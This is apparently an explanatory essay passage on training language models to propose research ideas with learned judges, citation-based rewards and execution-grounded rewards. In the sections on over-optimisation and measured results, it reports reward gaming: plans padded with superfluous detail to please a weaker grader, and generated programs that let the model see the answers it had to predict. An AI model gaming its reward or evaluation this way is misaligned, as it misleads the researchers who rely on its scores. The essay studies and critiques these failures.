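Tong and colleagues ask for much less than a whole paper. Their Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. The four-billion-parameter Scientific Judge, trained on citations, then compares every pair of ideas for the same starting paper. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

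rᵢ = (number of wins) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas in the group. Suppose there are four ideas and the judge prefers A to all the others, B to C and D, and C to D. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages as usual.

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner. Four terrible ideas earn the same average reward as four excellent ones, so the model never learns that a whole group was bad. The actual training used groups of eight, so each idea was compared with seven others. An idea can't win exactly half of seven comparisons, so some ideas always get a positive advantage and others a negative one. If the eight ideas are equally good, the model learns from the judge's noise.

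Three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the final contests by majority vote, with 200 starting papers in each test.

| Judge used in training the 30-billion-parameter model | Wins over the untrained model, January to July papers | Wins over the untrained model, August to December papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same 4B model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

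An even contest would give 50%. Measured from there, the untrained judge alone produced 23 of the 31.5 points gained on the first test and 20.5 of the 33 on the second, so much of the improvement didn't need citation training. The remaining gain is probably real by the evaluators' standard, since it appears in both tests.

The paper also compared the trained model's ideas with ideas from the three evaluators themselves. On the earlier papers, the trained model beat GPT-5.2 in 61.0% of comparisons and GLM-5 in 58.5%, but it beat Gemini 3 Pro in only 43.0%. The untrained version had won 37.5%, 33.0% and 20.5%, respectively. This is a large improvement for a small model, but the paper's conclusion that it beats "strong LLM baselines" is true of only two of the three.

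Language models decided all these comparisons, and their task was the same one the judge was trained on, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count if both appeared at the same time. Their majority vote had predicted real citation counts well, but that test used real papers with wide citation gaps. An idea with a feature that language models generally overrate could score well with both the judge and the evaluators.

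The prompt also encourages this by asking for an abstract like that of a typical paper, so the ideas often come with results. For example, Scientific Thinker proposes a training method that rewards a model for exploring answers it is uncertain about. The abstract says that the method recovers more correct answers, though nobody has tested it. The untrained model's abstracts make similar claims, so an evaluator who takes both at face value is comparing imagined results.

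### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The best evidence on how such ideas turn out comes from an experiment that didn't train a model to write research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. Reviewers had already rated the ideas before anyone carried them out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers, which other reviewers rated without knowing where the ideas came from.

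| Rating out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind. Their final deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the larger drop in their scores is. Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished papers saw the results and noticed missing baselines, high costs and unsuitable metrics.

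The researchers had changed some details of the experiments. For example, they dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusion.

Selection may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked candidates in a tournament. If the tournament favoured ideas that sound good, the same qualities could have misled human readers.

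The study covers only prompting techniques and uses a 2024 model, so current models may show a smaller gap. But it suggests that a reward based on how ideas read, even to human experts, can favor worse ideas.

Studies from 2026 add to this concern, though none repeats the experiment. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model propose 200 ideas using literature from before June 2023 and checked whether similar papers later appeared. An idea scored well if a closely matching paper was highly cited or reached a top conference. Among the 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature, this score correlated negatively with another language model's ratings of novelty (−0.29) and expected impact (−0.22). Jiang found that the judge overrated grand, vague proposals and warns against training idea generators on scores from such judges.

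This test is also biased against truly original ideas, which may match no later paper. The generating model's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang treats those months as a safety margin, but they make leakage possible, because the model could have been trained on some of the papers its ideas were supposed to match.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, also found that language models rated machine-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. The models' preference for these questions was even stronger in direct comparisons. Unlike Jiang's vague proposals, many of the questions were too narrow or too close to their source. The models often missed these problems unless the prompt asked about them.

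The quality of a paper's ideas may also be only weakly related to the quality of its execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated and human economics papers and attributes 71% of the quality gap to ideas and 29% to execution, with a correlation of only 0.098 between the two. Rewarding a model only for its ideas would not close the execution gap.

### Over-optimisation during training

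Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, observed over-optimisation directly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded each plan against a checklist extracted from a published paper, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model not used to compute the reward, also graded the plans.

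Both graders' scores rose at first, but from about step 120 the training grader's scores kept rising while Claude's no longer kept pace. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Claude also rated the plans as increasingly wasteful of money and effort, while the training grader scored them as improving on this too. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

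They then paid for fresh human judgements, with three experts comparing the plans for each of 100 research goals.

| Criterion | Share of experts' judgements favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

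So an imperfect learned reward can produce real improvement if training stops in time. But the plans had already become more complicated by step 100, before the overall scores diverged, so tracking a second grader's total score is not enough to catch the problem. Individual verdicts were also noisy. A jury of three frontier models agreed only modestly with the human consensus (kappa = 0.297).

The training used no penalty for drifting from the original model. In tests on a smaller model, removing the penalty raised Claude's score from 23.3% to 29.7% of checklist items, so a weak penalty isn't necessarily a mistake. Scientific Thinker's penalty has a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.03 for Scientific Judge. The lower weight leaves Scientific Thinker much freer to find both better ideas and the judge's weaknesses, which makes an independent check more important.

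### What each kind of judge invites

A judge trained on reviews is likely to encourage papers that look ready for submission, with tidy structure, plausible tables and answers to common criticisms. CycleReviewer did overrate papers that were selected because it scored them highly, but nobody has shown that polish was the reason. The experts rated the presentation of CycleResearcher's papers (2.8 out of 4) above their soundness (2.6) and contribution (2.2), but they ranked these qualities in the same order for papers by AI Scientist, which was not trained on CycleReviewer.

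A judge trained on citations is likely to favour fashionable topics and broad claims, because these help real papers get cited. The examples that Tong and colleagues print fit this. Gemini 3 Pro preferred one of Scientific Thinker's ideas partly because it was "better-branded" and another partly because its methods were "trending". In other verdicts, evaluators praised ideas because many researchers could reuse them, which is a better reason. These are the evaluators' explanations for three chosen examples, so they don't establish that training made the ideas more fashionable. Comparing the topics and breadth of all the ideas before and after training would test that.

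Citation-trained models could also reinforce research fashions. If many researchers used the same model to choose projects, they would crowd into the same topics and cite one another, and the next judge would be trained on those citations. No experiment here tests this prediction.

### Checking against people and experiments

New human ratings are the easiest serious check, provided the raters see typical outputs as well as the best ones and don't know which model wrote each. But people reading an idea can make the same mistakes as the judge, as the 43 projects showed, so some ideas also need to be tested in experiments.

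*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used experimental results as the reward. A model proposed changes to a program that trains language models, another model wrote the code, and the system ran it. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was its accuracy. The other was a race to train a small language model, and the reward was the reciprocal of that model's prediction error. Ideas whose code failed received no reward.

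RL raised the average reward on the mathematics task from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each batch didn't steadily improve. On the other task, the model settled on two simple changes, which made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. One reason is that RL favours ideas with a high average reward. In an invented example, a safe idea always gives 50% accuracy, while a bold one gives 70% a fifth of the time and otherwise crashes. Their average rewards are 0.50 and 0.14, so RL favours the safe idea, though a scientist looking for a breakthrough would want the bold one.

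An evolutionary search did better. It kept the successful ideas and used frontier models to generate variations and new proposals. This raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution from a Stanford course (68.8%). On the other task, it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, still far behind the human record of 2.1 minutes. The search selected ideas using the same validation data as the reported results, so some of the gain may be luck.

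Models can exploit even measured results. During development, some generated programs let the language model see the words it had to predict, so Si and colleagues had to lock down the evaluation. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a subtler form of the problem, in which automated research systems can settle on a narrow set of edits that reliably improve the metric, sometimes without improving the underlying system. Testing the winning ideas on new data or at a larger scale would catch some of these cases.

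The computing required limits how often anyone can do this. Each batch of 128 ideas on the second task occupied 1,024 graphics processors, and most sciences can't run their experiments on a computer at all. A compromise that needs fewer experiments is to let a learned judge screen the ideas, test only some of them, and then retrain the judge on the outcomes. The tested sample should include ideas that the judge rejected. Otherwise the experiments can show which ideas it overrated, but not which good ones it rejected.
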